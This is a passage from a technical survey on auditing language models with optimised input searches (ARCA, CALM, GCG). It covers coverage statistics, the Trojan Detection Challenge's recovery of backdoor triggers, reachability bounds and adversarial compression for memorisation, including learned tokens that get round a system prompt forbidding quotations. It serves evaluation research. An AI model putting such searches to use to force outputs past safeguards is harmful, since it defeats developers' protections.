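Suppose the target set has four names, and each reply contains exactly one of them. After 100 queries, one auditor has 97 hits on one name and one hit on each of the other three, while another auditor has 50 hits on each of two names.

| Auditor | Hits | Coverage | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 97, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.17 | 1.18 |
| Two-name | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.69 | 2.00 |

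The lopsided auditor has the higher coverage and the lower effective number. Its coverage is also fragile, since three of its four names depend on a single reply each. If a reply contains name $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected coverage after $n$ independent queries is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[1 - (1 - p_i)^n\right].$$

Taking the observed shares as the true probabilities gives these values:

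| Queries | Lopsided auditor | Two-name auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.29 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.90 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The two-name auditor is ahead for the first 40 queries and behind after that, so a coverage figure is of little use without the number of queries. The lopsided auditor was also lucky to reach all four names in 100 queries, since with these probabilities it would reach 2.90 on average.

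When two runs have different lengths, a researcher can compare them without sending new queries. If $m$ of a run's $T$ queries are picked at random, the expected number of names among them is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[1 - \binom{T - c_i}{m} \Big/ \binom{T}{m}\right].$$

For the lopsided auditor and $m = 10$, the frequent name is certain to appear, because only three queries lack it. Each of the three other names has a 10% chance of appearing, so the expected number of distinct names is 1.30. Ecologists call this calculation rarefaction.

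### CALM's coverage curves

Zheng and colleagues plot the L0 norm of the coverage against the number of queries for their four target models. They report that CALM's coverage varied less than that of plain reinforcement learning, especially on Llama-3-8B, and take this as a sign of better coverage and stability. Lower variance indicates stability but not better coverage, since an auditor that elicited exactly three names in every run would have no variance. Better coverage requires a higher average, and the paper's text gives no figures for the averages.

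In a further experiment on Llama-3-8B, Zheng and colleagues raised the weight of the bonus for rare tokens from 10 to 100. Coverage rose quickly at first, then slowly, while entropy started high, fell gradually and levelled off. They interpret this as a balance between exploring and concentrating on the most relevant outputs.

It isn't clear what the entropy curve measures. The paper first calls it the entropy of set coverage and later the entropy of the token distribution, and gives no formula for it or for coverage in the main text or appendices. If it's the entropy of the hits, the auditor increasingly favoured a few names while still finding an occasional new one, much like the lopsided auditor. If it's the entropy of tokens, it shows only that the text became less varied, which needn't affect the number of names.

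The high starting value may favour the second interpretation. The entropy of $k$ hits can't exceed $\ln k$, and there are normally few hits early in training. But this is weak evidence, because the first point on the curve could already include many queries.

It's also unclear whether the coverage curve is a running total. A running total can't fall, and it includes names that only an early version of the auditor elicited. That's fine for someone who wants a collection of working inputs and has saved them all. To find out what the trained auditor can do, a researcher would have to stop training and count the names in a fresh batch of replies. Zheng and colleagues have released their code, so anyone reproducing the curves can take the definitions from it.

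### What a success rate implies about coverage

ARCA searches for one assigned name at a time, so its success rate does set a minimum for coverage. Let $s_i$ be the share of runs for name $i$ that succeed. ARCA has reached the name at least once if $s_i > 0$, and no share can be larger than 1, so

$$\text{names reached} = \sum_{i=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}[s_i > 0] \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{100} s_i = 100 \times 0.72 = 72.$$

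ARCA's average of 72% on GPT-2 therefore means that it reached at least 72 names, and more if it succeeded in only some of the runs for any name. For example, if it always succeeded for half of the names and succeeded in 44% of runs for the other half, the average would be 72%, but five runs per name would reach about 97 names. The published rate also averages over several input lengths, and each length gives the search more chances to reach a name.

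AutoPrompt's 58% success rate means that it reached at least 58 names. If it succeeded equally often on every name, five runs would reach about 99, possibly more than ARCA reached. A higher success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean higher coverage.

Dividing a plain success rate by the normalised rate from the same experiment also gives a measure of coverage, the share of targets that at least one search reached.

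### Deciding which replies count

Coverage also depends on how the program recognises a name. Zheng and colleagues reward a reply if it contains a name from their list, but don't state how the list writes the names. One of their examples of a factual error is a reply that gives Georgia's senators as "Ossoff and Sen. John McCain". A program that looks for surnames would count Jon Ossoff, but one that looks for full names would count nobody. McCain died in 2018, so he isn't on a list of current senators.

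Matching on full names can miss replies that a person would accept. Zheng and colleagues write "Christopher Coons" in one of their inputs, but newspapers usually call him Chris Coons. Their instructions to the auditor put the surname first, as in "Boozman John", which would rarely appear in a reply. Jones and colleagues use everyday forms such as "Ed Markey" and "Chuck Grassley" for ARCA's targets. Accents can also cause misses, since a model may write "Lujan" for Ben Ray Luján.

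Surnames alone create the opposite problem. Jones and colleagues used the Senate of October 2022, which had two members named Scott and others named King, Young, Lee and Paul. Even a full name can belong to several people. "John Kennedy" is the name of both a senator for Louisiana and a former president. Jones and colleagues list GPT-2's completion of "Kansas Treasurer" with this name as a factual error. The senator used to be the treasurer of Louisiana, so the model may have associated the office with the right man but the wrong state.

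False matches distort coverage more than they distort a success rate. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains "King" in some unrelated sense. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to the success rate, but after 5,000 replies there's a 99% chance that the program has counted Angus King as covered. Checking coverage by hand takes little work, because a person needs to find only one correct reply per name, or at most 100 in total.

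The program must also search only the text that the target model wrote. In CALM's published examples, the column for the target model's output repeats the input before the continuation, so a program that searched the whole column would count names that the auditor had written.

#### Old lists and unreachable names

A list of senators goes out of date and may be older or newer than the target model. GPT-2 dates from 2019, but Jon Ossoff became a senator in 2021. ARCA still reached his name with the input "runoff embattled elector", presumably because he had lost a well-known runoff for the House of Representatives in 2017. It reached Tommy Tuberville, who also took office in 2021, with an input about a football coach in Cincinnati, his former job. These hits show that GPT-2 associates the names with certain words, but not that it identifies them as the names of senators.

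A newer model's correct answers can count as failures. CALM's instructions name Marco Rubio as a senator for Florida, an office he left in January 2025. If the list contained Rubio but not his successor, a reply naming only the successor would earn no reward.

Some names may be unreachable with the permitted inputs. If 20 of 100 names are unreachable and a search finds the other 80, its coverage is 80% of the list but 100% of what was possible. Researchers rarely know which names are unreachable. They can use the number of names that any method has reached as the denominator, but it grows whenever a new method reaches a name that no earlier method had. Reporting the number of names found, along with the size and date of the list, avoids this changing denominator.

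### Varied inputs and varied names

CALM's bonus for rare tokens and the novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues both encourage variety in the inputs, which isn't the same as coverage. An auditor could write 1,000 different questions that all elicit the name "Lindsey Graham". Conversely, a single input such as "One of the U.S. senators is" could elicit many names if the target model samples its replies.

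Under greedy decoding there is a one-way connection. Each input then has only one reply, so if each reply contains at most one name, covering 50 names takes at least 50 different inputs. In terms of entropy,

$$H(\text{name}) \le H(\text{input}),$$

where both entropies refer to the successful queries. Variety in the inputs is therefore necessary, but it isn't sufficient. Under sampling, it isn't even necessary.

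Rewarding only the variety of inputs would favour random text. A 2023 red-teaming competition therefore multiplied its diversity score by the success rate, so that random inputs would score low. The combined score still doesn't measure whether the successful inputs elicit different names.

### Recovering inputs that someone planted

Another track of the same competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge (2023), measured how much of a set of inputs a search could recover. The organisers had fine-tuned a language model to produce 100 target strings, each in response to ten planted inputs called triggers. Contestants received all of the target strings but the triggers for only 20 of them. For each of the other 80, they had to submit 20 guesses at the triggers, each 5 to 50 tokens long.

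The challenge used two measures, which Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe in detail. Both use BLEU, a score from machine translation that runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The reverse-engineered attack success rate, or REASR, compares what the model produces with what it should have produced:

$$\text{REASR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \text{BLEU}(G_j, T_j).$$

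Here $G_j$ is the model's greedy output for a guess, cut to the length of the target string $T_j$. Recall compares the guesses with the planted triggers. For one target string with planted triggers $u_1, \dots, u_{10}$ and guesses $v_1, \dots, v_{20}$, it is

$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{a=1}^{10} \; \max_{1 \le b \le 20} \text{BLEU}(v_b, u_a).$$

Recall gives each planted trigger the score of the guess most similar to it. If a contestant submitted the same correct trigger 20 times, REASR, which works like an average success rate, would be 1. Recall would be only about 0.1, plus any credit for overlap between that guess and the other nine triggers, so it works like set coverage with partial credit.

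The final ranking used the average of the two measures. Maloyan and colleagues compare the winning entry with several standard methods:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| Universal triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| GCG | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team produced the target strings almost perfectly but recovered hardly any of the planted triggers. Random sentences similar to the known triggers would have had a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 through accidental overlaps in wording. Similarly, ARCA had the highest REASR among the standard methods but the lowest recall.

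The high REASR was partly due to where the searches started. One team found that a search for one target's trigger converged much faster when it began with a trigger planted for an unrelated target. The team kept pools of successful inputs and started new searches from them. It also dropped guesses that were too similar to one another, which makes sense under the recall formula because a near-duplicate rarely improves the best match for any trigger.

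Neither step solved the problem that many other inputs also produce the target strings. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines a planted trigger as successful if the target output almost always follows it and almost never follows an input without it. The searches in the challenge found many inputs that produced the target output without the trigger. The paper still describes reconstructing triggers as an unsolved task.

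Recall can be measured here only because the organisers knew which inputs they had planted. Nobody has a complete list of the inputs that make GPT-2 write "John Cornyn", so ARCA and CALM can measure coverage of names but not of inputs.

### Estimating the names still missing

When a search has found 60 of 100 names, more queries may or may not find others. Methods that statisticians developed for counting species and words can help estimate whether they will, based on how many names have appeared only once or twice.

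The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next query will elicit a new name. If $f_1$ is the number of names with exactly one hit in $n$ queries, the estimate is

$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

To see why, assume that each reply contains at most one name, and imagine that any one of the $n$ queries had come last. That query would have produced a new name only if its reply contained a name found in no other reply, which is true of exactly $f_1$ queries.

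Suppose 1,000 queries have produced 60 different names, 12 of which appeared once and 6 twice. The estimated chance that the next query produces a new name is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, so another 100 queries would add about one name.

Chao1, an estimator that the statistician Anne Chao proposed in 1984, concerns the total number of names that the auditor would eventually elicit. It adds an estimate of the unseen names to the number already seen:

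$$\hat{S} = \|c\|_0 + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2},$$

where $f_2$ is the number of names with exactly two hits. In the example, this gives 60 + 144/12 = 72 names.

The second term comes from an inequality. If a rare name has an expected number of hits $\lambda_i = n p_i$, it gets no hit with a probability of about $e^{-\lambda_i}$, one hit with $\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}$ and two hits with $\lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}/2$. Summing over the names and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

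$$\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i}\Big)\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}\Big).$$

In expected counts, this means $f_1^2 \le f_0 \times 2 f_2$, where $f_0$ is the number of unseen names. Chao1 therefore estimates a lower limit, and the true total can be much higher if many names are extremely rare.

Small counts make the estimate unreliable. The lopsided auditor has three names with one hit and none with two, so the formula would divide by zero. A common correction replaces the second term with $f_1(f_1 - 1)/(2(f_2 + 1))$. Here that term equals 3, so the estimated total is seven names, although the set has only four. If the list is known, a researcher can at least cap the estimate at its length. For the two-name auditor, both methods estimate that nothing is missing.

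Both estimates assume independent queries from an auditor that doesn't change. CALM's training violates this because the auditor changes after every batch and the bonus steers it away from familiar tokens. The estimates would be appropriate for a sample taken after training, but they would still apply only to that auditor. If Chao1 gives 72 out of 100 names, a search such as ARCA that targets each name directly may still reach the other 28 easily.

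### Choosing a few inputs that cover many names

An auditor may find thousands of working inputs, but a researcher who wants to repeat the test on each new version of a model would prefer a short list. The task is then to choose $k$ inputs that together elicit as many names as possible. If $A_x$ is the set of names in the reply to input $x$, the aim is

$$\max_{|X| = k} \Big|\bigcup_{x \in X} A_x\Big|.$$

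The maximum-coverage problem is to choose the $k$ inputs whose replies together contain the most names. If every reply contains only one name, this is trivial, since any $k$ inputs whose replies contain different names will do. When replies list several names, the number of combinations to consider grows quickly, and no known fast method always finds the best one.

A greedy method works well, though. It starts with the input that covers the most names and then repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most new names. (This is a rule for choosing inputs and has nothing to do with greedy decoding.) Suppose three inputs elicit the following names from a set of six:

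| Input | Names elicited |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 3, 4, 6 |

For $k = 2$, the greedy method picks A and then B or C, which covers five names. The best choice, B and C, covers all six.

The greedy method can't do much worse than this. Let OPT be the number of names that the best $k$ inputs cover. If the method has covered $C_t$ names after $t$ steps, the best $k$ inputs would together add at least $\text{OPT} - C_t$ new names. At least one of them must therefore add a $k$-th of that number, and the greedy method picks an input that adds at least as many. Each step shrinks the gap to OPT by a factor of $1 - 1/k$ or better, so after $k$ steps

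$$C_k \ge \left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k\right] \text{OPT} \ge \left(1 - \frac{1}{e}\right) \text{OPT}.$$

The method always covers at least 63% of the best possible number, and for $k = 2$ at least 75%.

The same guarantee holds when the target model samples its replies. If input $x$ elicits name $i$ with probability $p_i(x)$, and the researcher sends each chosen input once, the expected coverage is

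$$F(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[1 - \prod_{x \in X} (1 - p_i(x))\Big].$$

An input still adds less to this sum as the list grows, and the argument depends on this property. In practice, the researcher must estimate the probabilities from a limited number of replies, and should then check the coverage of the chosen inputs on new replies.

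## Which outputs can be reached, and what a success shows

An output is reachable if at least one permitted input makes the target model produce it. Finding one such input proves that the output is reachable, but a failed search is inconclusive. When a search elicits 72 of 100 names, the other 28 may be unreachable, or the search may have missed inputs that work.

### Reachable sets

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrow their definitions from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and cars. The model has to continue a fixed text $x_0$, and the searcher may put up to $k$ tokens $u$ in front of it. The reachable set contains every output $y$ that greedy decoding produces for at least one such $u$:

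$$R^k(x_0) = \{\, y : f(u \oplus x_0) = y \text{ for some } u \text{ with } |u| \le k \,\}.$$

In the strictest sense, a model is controllable if every possible output is reachable from every fixed text. Nobody can test that, so Bhargava and colleagues define a weaker property relative to a dataset of fixed texts and desired outputs. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable if

$$\Pr\left[y \notin R^k(x_0)\right] \le \epsilon$$

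for a pair drawn from the dataset. If ten tokens are enough for all but 3% of the pairs, for example, the model is controllable with $k = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.03$.

Their experiments use fixed texts from Wikipedia and outputs of a single token. For each pair, they first tried inputs of one, two and three tokens with a simple method of their own, then inputs of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens with GCG, and stopped at the first success. These are the results for Falcon-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

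| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that comes next in the article | 97.2% |
| One of the 75 tokens the model ranks highest | 89.4% |
| A token drawn at random from the model's whole ranking | 46.4% |

The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the next token in an article is often already the model's top-ranked token. The second comes from only 25 fixed texts, with 75 targets each. The third is more surprising because, among the random tokens that the search reached, the number of input tokens needed hardly depended on the target's initial rank. Some of the lowest-ranked tokens moved to first place with four or fewer input tokens, so a low initial probability is weak evidence that an output is unreachable.

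Bhargava and colleagues' search failed to reach over half of the random tokens. They call these tokens unreachable, but the experiment doesn't show that no input could produce them. As they say elsewhere, a search gives a lower limit on the reachable set. Their definition of reachability also lets the input contain the target token, so copying may account for some of the successes.

#### An upper limit for one attention layer

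To rule outputs out, Bhargava and colleagues analyse a single self-attention layer, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. At each position $i$ of the fixed text, the layer computes a weighted average of vectors, one for each token it can see. Let $a_i$ be this average without any added input, and let $g_i$ be the sum of its unnormalised weights. The $k$ added tokens contribute a vector $c_i$ and a total weight $D_i$, so the output becomes

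$$Y_i = \frac{g_i a_i + c_i}{g_i + D_i}.$$

Suppose the searcher wants $Y_i$ to equal some vector $Y_i^*$. The part of $a_i$ perpendicular to $Y_i^*$, written $a_{i,\perp}$, then has to disappear, and only $c_i$ can cancel it. But each added token contributes a vector of limited length with a limited weight, so $c_i$ can't be longer than $k e^{\alpha} \sigma_v M$. Here $M$ is the greatest length of an added token's embedding, $\sigma_v$ is the most that the layer can stretch it, and $\alpha$ is the highest possible attention score. The desired output is therefore unreachable if, at any position,

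$$\|a_{i,\perp}\| > k\,\frac{e^{\alpha} \sigma_v M}{g_i}.$$

If the left side is 3 and the fraction is 0.5, five added tokens can't be enough. With six, the theorem no longer rules out the output, but it doesn't show that six will work.

We can conclude little about names from this result. A real model has many such layers with other operations between them, and Bhargava and colleagues leave extending the result to whole blocks as an open problem. The theorem is also about reaching one exact vector, whereas greedy decoding needs only a vector that gives the right token the highest score. The limit may also be loose, since it assumes that every added token gets the highest possible weight. With $\alpha = 10$, the factor $e^{\alpha}$ is about 22,000.

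### Tokens that can never rank first

The last step of a model can make some tokens unreachable whatever the input is. The model turns the text so far into a vector $h$ and gives each token $v$ the score $w_v^\top h$, where $w_v$ is a fixed vector of weights. Suppose that one token's weights are an average of other tokens' weights, $w_t = \sum_i \lambda_i w_i$, with non-negative $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. Then

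$$w_t^\top h = \sum_i \lambda_i\, w_i^\top h \le \max_i\, w_i^\top h,$$

and token $t$ can never score higher than all the others.

For example, suppose three tokens have the weights (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), and a fourth has (0, 0). The fourth always scores 0. The other three scores always add up to 0, so at least one of them is 0 or higher, and the fourth token can tie for the highest score but never have it alone. Greedy decoding will therefore practically never produce a string that contains this token, although sampling could.

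Such tokens can exist because a vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions in $h$. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for them in 150 public models. For each token, they ran a quick search for a vector $h$ that gives it the highest score. If the search failed, they used linear programming, a slower exact method that either found such a vector or proved that none exists within a generous range. Their method also handles models that add a constant to each token's score.

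Thirteen of the 143 translation models had unreachable tokens, and none of the seven language models did. The affected tokens were rare and mostly noise, so a senator's name is unlikely to be unreachable for this reason. But a token that passes the test may still be unreachable, because the test shows only that a suitable $h$ exists, and there may be no text for which the model computes that $h$. For a name of several tokens, the same input must also produce a suitable $h$ at every step.

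### Longer targets and longer inputs

Length sets a limit that requires no knowledge of the model. Under greedy decoding each input gives one output, so a model can't have more reachable outputs than permitted inputs. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, inputs of up to $k$ tokens can reach at most about

$$\frac{V^k}{V^n} = \frac{1}{V^{\,n-k}}$$

of all sequences of $n$ tokens. For GPT-2's 50,000 tokens, two-token inputs can reach no more than one in 50,000 of the three-token sequences. That still leaves room for 2.5 billion sequences, so the limit excludes most random strings but no particular name.

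Bhargava and colleagues found that the share of targets missed fell roughly log-linearly with input length within the range they tested. Each extra token seems to have removed a similar proportion of the remaining failures. They ask whether this would continue for longer inputs.

Once the input is longer than the target, the counting limit no longer applies, and often a trivial solution is to include the target in the input and ask the model to repeat it. The suffixes in the random-token test of *Claudini* were long enough for this, but of all the optimizers and agents, only an agent based on GPT-5.5 found the solution. A search that replaces one token at a time probably has trouble finding it because the instruction and the copied tokens are of little use without each other.

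Reaching an output is informative only when the rules prevent the model from copying it from the input, for example by banning tokens shared between the input and output, as ARCA does, or by requiring the input to be shorter than the output.

### Memorisation as compression

Schwarzschild and colleagues use the second restriction in their adversarial compression ratio, under which a text counts as memorised if a shorter input elicits it exactly. Their search for the shortest such input, MiniPrompt, starts with five random tokens and runs GCG for up to 200 steps. If the model produces the text exactly, MiniPrompt runs GCG again with one token fewer. If not, it runs GCG again with five more tokens and a higher step limit.

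The main alternative is to give the model the beginning of a training text and check whether it produces the rest. A developer can defeat this test without removing the text from the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat a system prompt telling it not to give famous quotes. The model then refused an ordinary request for a quote, but a few learned tokens still made it produce the quote. They also tested models fine-tuned to forget particular texts, and the ratios were not much lower than before. In these cases, the search found information that ordinary use would not have revealed.

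One weakness of the measure is that it counts tokens instead of information. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a freely chosen token carries about 15 bits. Ordinary text is more predictable, so each of its tokens carries less. A 20-token passage whose tokens each have a probability of 1/8 carries only 60 bits, as much as four freely chosen input tokens. There are about 10¹⁸ possible four-token inputs. If their outputs behaved like independent draws from the model, roughly one of them would produce the passage even if it was not in the training data, and the ratio would be 20/4 = 5.

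GCG would almost certainly fail to find that one input, which may be part of why texts published after training didn't compress in the tests. Schwarzschild and colleagues use a threshold of 1 in their experiments but leave the right choice open. They also allow for a stricter threshold, which could be the ratio achieved on the text by an ordinary compression program or by another language model that has certainly not seen it. A ratio slightly above 1 on a predictable text is weak evidence of memorisation, but a very high ratio on an unusual text is hard to explain without it.

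The learned tokens may also hint at the output. In the two-token example, they are "Iron" and "imper", and the quotation begins with "Imperfection". The ratio for this example does not count the fixed request for a famous quote. The other 15 words still had to come from the model, but the request and the first letters had narrowed the choice to a few quotations.

### Errors, old facts and associations

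In the senators experiment, Jones and colleagues look at what the input and the name mean together. They sort their selected finds into factual errors, temporal errors (facts that used to be true) and completions that could be offensive in context. All of these examples are from GPT-2:

| Type | Input | Completion | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Kansas Treasurer | John Kennedy | was treasurer of Louisiana |
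| Factual error | Maine lawmakers Speaker | Thom Tillis | was speaker in North Carolina |
| Factual error | Ohio Fargo governor | Mike Rounds | was governor of South Dakota |
| Temporal error | Florida govenor | Rick Scott | left the office in 2019 |
| Temporal error | Senate judiciary Chairman | Chuck Grassley | chaired the committee until 2019 |
| Offensive association | billionaire Senator | Bernie Sanders | is known for criticising billionaires |

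All three factual errors follow the pattern noted earlier for John Kennedy, with the right office but the wrong state. This is a plausible weakness that an auditor could test on other offices.

The temporal errors are less serious. The completion about Scott is outdated, but GPT-2 came out in February 2019, a month after he left office, so nearly all its training text would have described him as the governor. Another input in this category, "Obama challenger", leads to Mitt Romney, who challenged Barack Obama in 2012, so it's debatable whether this is an error.

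The associations are the hardest to interpret. "Billionaire Senator" could mean that the model represents Sanders as a billionaire, or only that his name often appears near the word. In the same list, "signing retired astronaut" leads to Mark Kelly, who is a retired astronaut.

CALM's table of errors has two categories, factual and temporal. In one factual error, the target model lists Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin as a senator for South Dakota. In the temporal error, it lists Pat Roberts, who left the Senate in 2021, as a senator for Kansas. Zheng and colleagues also classify as a factual error the statement that people have accused John McCain and Lindsey Graham of being "anti-American", and give "Inconsistency with mainstream views" as the explanation. The statement is unfavourable, but disagreeing with mainstream views doesn't make it false.

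The table doesn't show which target model wrote each sentence or where the auditor's input ended, and both affect how an error should be judged. GPT-2 couldn't have learned from its training data that Roberts would leave in 2021, but Llama-3-8B, which came out in 2024, could have. If the auditor's input already contained the wrong name, the target model made no mistake. CALM's examples from the toxicity task do separate the two texts. In those, the auditor's part already mentions an accusation, a conviction or a prison cell, and the target model adds damaging details to the story.

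#### A completion is not always a statement

In ARCA's experiment with online comments, the targets were comments that readers had rated as toxic. Some were single words, such as "pig", "losers" and "gross". GPT-2 writes "pig" after "guinea", "losers" after "winners and" and "gross" after "Employee Net composite nominal". All three count as successes because the strings match, even though the words aren't insults in these contexts.

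Names raise a similar problem. "Kansas Treasurer John Kennedy" is a fragment, and the search doesn't take into account what the model would write next. Greedy decoding also returns the most probable name even if its probability is only 3%, in which case nearly every sampled reply would give a different name. To find out whether GPT-2 makes this mistake consistently, an auditor could check the probability of the name and try several other wordings of the question.

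### The objection from the size of the input space

A sceptic can object that with enough possible inputs, almost any output will follow one of them. Let $q$ be the share of permitted inputs that produce the target. The number of working inputs is then

$$V^k q.$$

If only one in ten billion of GPT-2's 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-token inputs led to "John Cornyn", 12,500 inputs would still work. Finding one of them shows that $q$ isn't zero, but it gives almost no evidence about what the model believes or what its users will see.

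The recovery tests by Skapars and colleagues give some evidence that many inputs lead to the same output. SODA recovered 99.9% of random inputs of up to three tokens when given the model's full scores at a single step, but only 16.7% when given 100 tokens of output text.

If someone claims that a company's model wrote an insult, an investigator may find an input that produces it, but this wouldn't show that anybody had ever sent that input. Skapars and colleagues call false claims of this kind slander attacks. They report that their method can check such claims without false positives, but only when it has the model's scores.

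Researchers also disagree about whether to include nonsense inputs in the analysis. Soatto and colleagues, whose work Bhargava and colleagues discuss, limit their theory to meaningful sentences because gibberish is unlike the text a model learned from. Bhargava and colleagues include gibberish because they want results that hold for the systems engineers build, which may receive it. A developer worried about attacks has to consider gibberish, since an attacker can send it deliberately, but a developer who wants to know what ordinary users will see can mostly ignore it.

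#### Readable inputs and base rates

The objection is weaker when the input is readable, because there are far fewer readable inputs than random ones. Only 50 inputs consist of a state's name followed by "Senator", so if one of them makes the model output the wrong person's name, the size of the input space can't explain the error. Fluency terms, fixed openings and bans on shared tokens all reduce the number of permitted inputs. But a short input can satisfy all three and still be odd, like "Russia USPS chairman", which GPT-2 completes with "Ed Markey".

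When a found input is readable, an auditor can also test similar inputs to measure how common the error is. After finding "Oklahoma Senator", for example, the auditor can try the other 49 states. If GPT-2 names the wrong person for 40 of the 50, it is generally bad at this kind of question, but if it does so for only two, the error is isolated. The published examples can't provide this rate because Jones and colleagues selected them. Estimating more general base rates requires the estimators of rare outputs from the section on scoring, and the results depend on the input distribution the auditor chooses.

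Jones and colleagues accept that an audit will return some false finds. They compare auditing with filtering, in which a program blocks suspicious replies while people are using the model. A false alarm in a filter suppresses a harmless reply, whereas one in an audit only takes time to dismiss, provided the audit also finds real problems. This is a good argument for using ARCA to find leads, but a single lead isn't evidence of what the model usually does.

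#### Inputs that work for a reason

An input that looks like nonsense may still work through something the model has learned. TRAP's first suffixes, for example, contained hints at the chosen number. Those hints also worked on other models, and the unintelligible inputs in *Prompts have evil twins* worked on several models. When an input transfers, its success is unlikely to be due to an accident in one model's weights. But transfer doesn't show that the output is typical of ordinary use, since models trained on similar text may share a strange reaction to the same input.

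Varying the words of an input one at a time can show which of them matter. Some of ARCA's published results allow this comparison. GPT-2 completes "swing Maine champ", "contraception Maine champ" and "swing Maine frontrunner" with "Maggie Hassan", a senator for New Hampshire. Changing "swing" to "contraception" makes no difference, so neither word seems to be essential. But "swing Maine senator" leads to Angus King, who does represent Maine. GPT-2 seems to associate Hassan with election talk in New England. It doesn't simply treat her as a senator from Maine, because it gives the right name when the input contains "senator".

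On the other hand, "avg volcano Senator" leads to Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a state with no volcanoes. There may be a reason for this completion too, but it isn't apparent from the input. Without further tests, the result shows only that Manchin's name is reachable.

### Why a failed search does not prove absence

Jones and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to certify that a model lacks a failure, rather than report only that an optimizer didn't find one. In principle, running the model once on every permitted input would settle this and reveal every reachable output. At 10,000 runs per second, this would take about three days for GPT-2's two-token inputs and 400 years for its three-token inputs.

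Random testing can't replace an exhaustive check. If none of a million random inputs works, the share of inputs that work could still be as high as about three in a million. Among all three-token inputs, that would be 375 million.

According to Skapars and colleagues, proving by optimisation that no permitted input produces a target output requires two conditions. The loss must be zero for every input that produces the target, and the search must find the lowest loss that any permitted input can give. If that lowest loss is above zero, no permitted input produces the target. Their loss for greedy decoding, which adds up how far each target token falls short of the model's first choice, meets the first condition. None of the searches guarantees the second, because each returns only the lowest loss it found. The exact test by Grivas and colleagues can prove that no input works because it examines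 only the model's final layer, where the problem is linear.

Even good searches can miss inputs that exist, so a failed search doesn't prove that no input produces the output. In the main recovery experiment by Skapars and colleagues, every output came from a real input, yet GCG and ARCA each missed about nine in ten of those inputs.

A failure can still count as evidence if the auditor knows how often the search succeeds on outputs that are certainly reachable. Such outputs are easy to make, by running the model on permitted inputs and keeping its replies. Suppose the auditor thinks a target has a 50% chance of being reachable. If the search finds 90% of reachable outputs, a failure lowers this chance to

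$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5} \approx 9\%.$$

If the search finds only 30% of the test outputs, the chance that the target is reachable falls only to 41%. The calculation assumes that the target, if reachable, is about as hard to find as the test outputs. A rare failure is probably harder to find because fewer inputs lead to it, so the chance that it is reachable would be higher than calculated.
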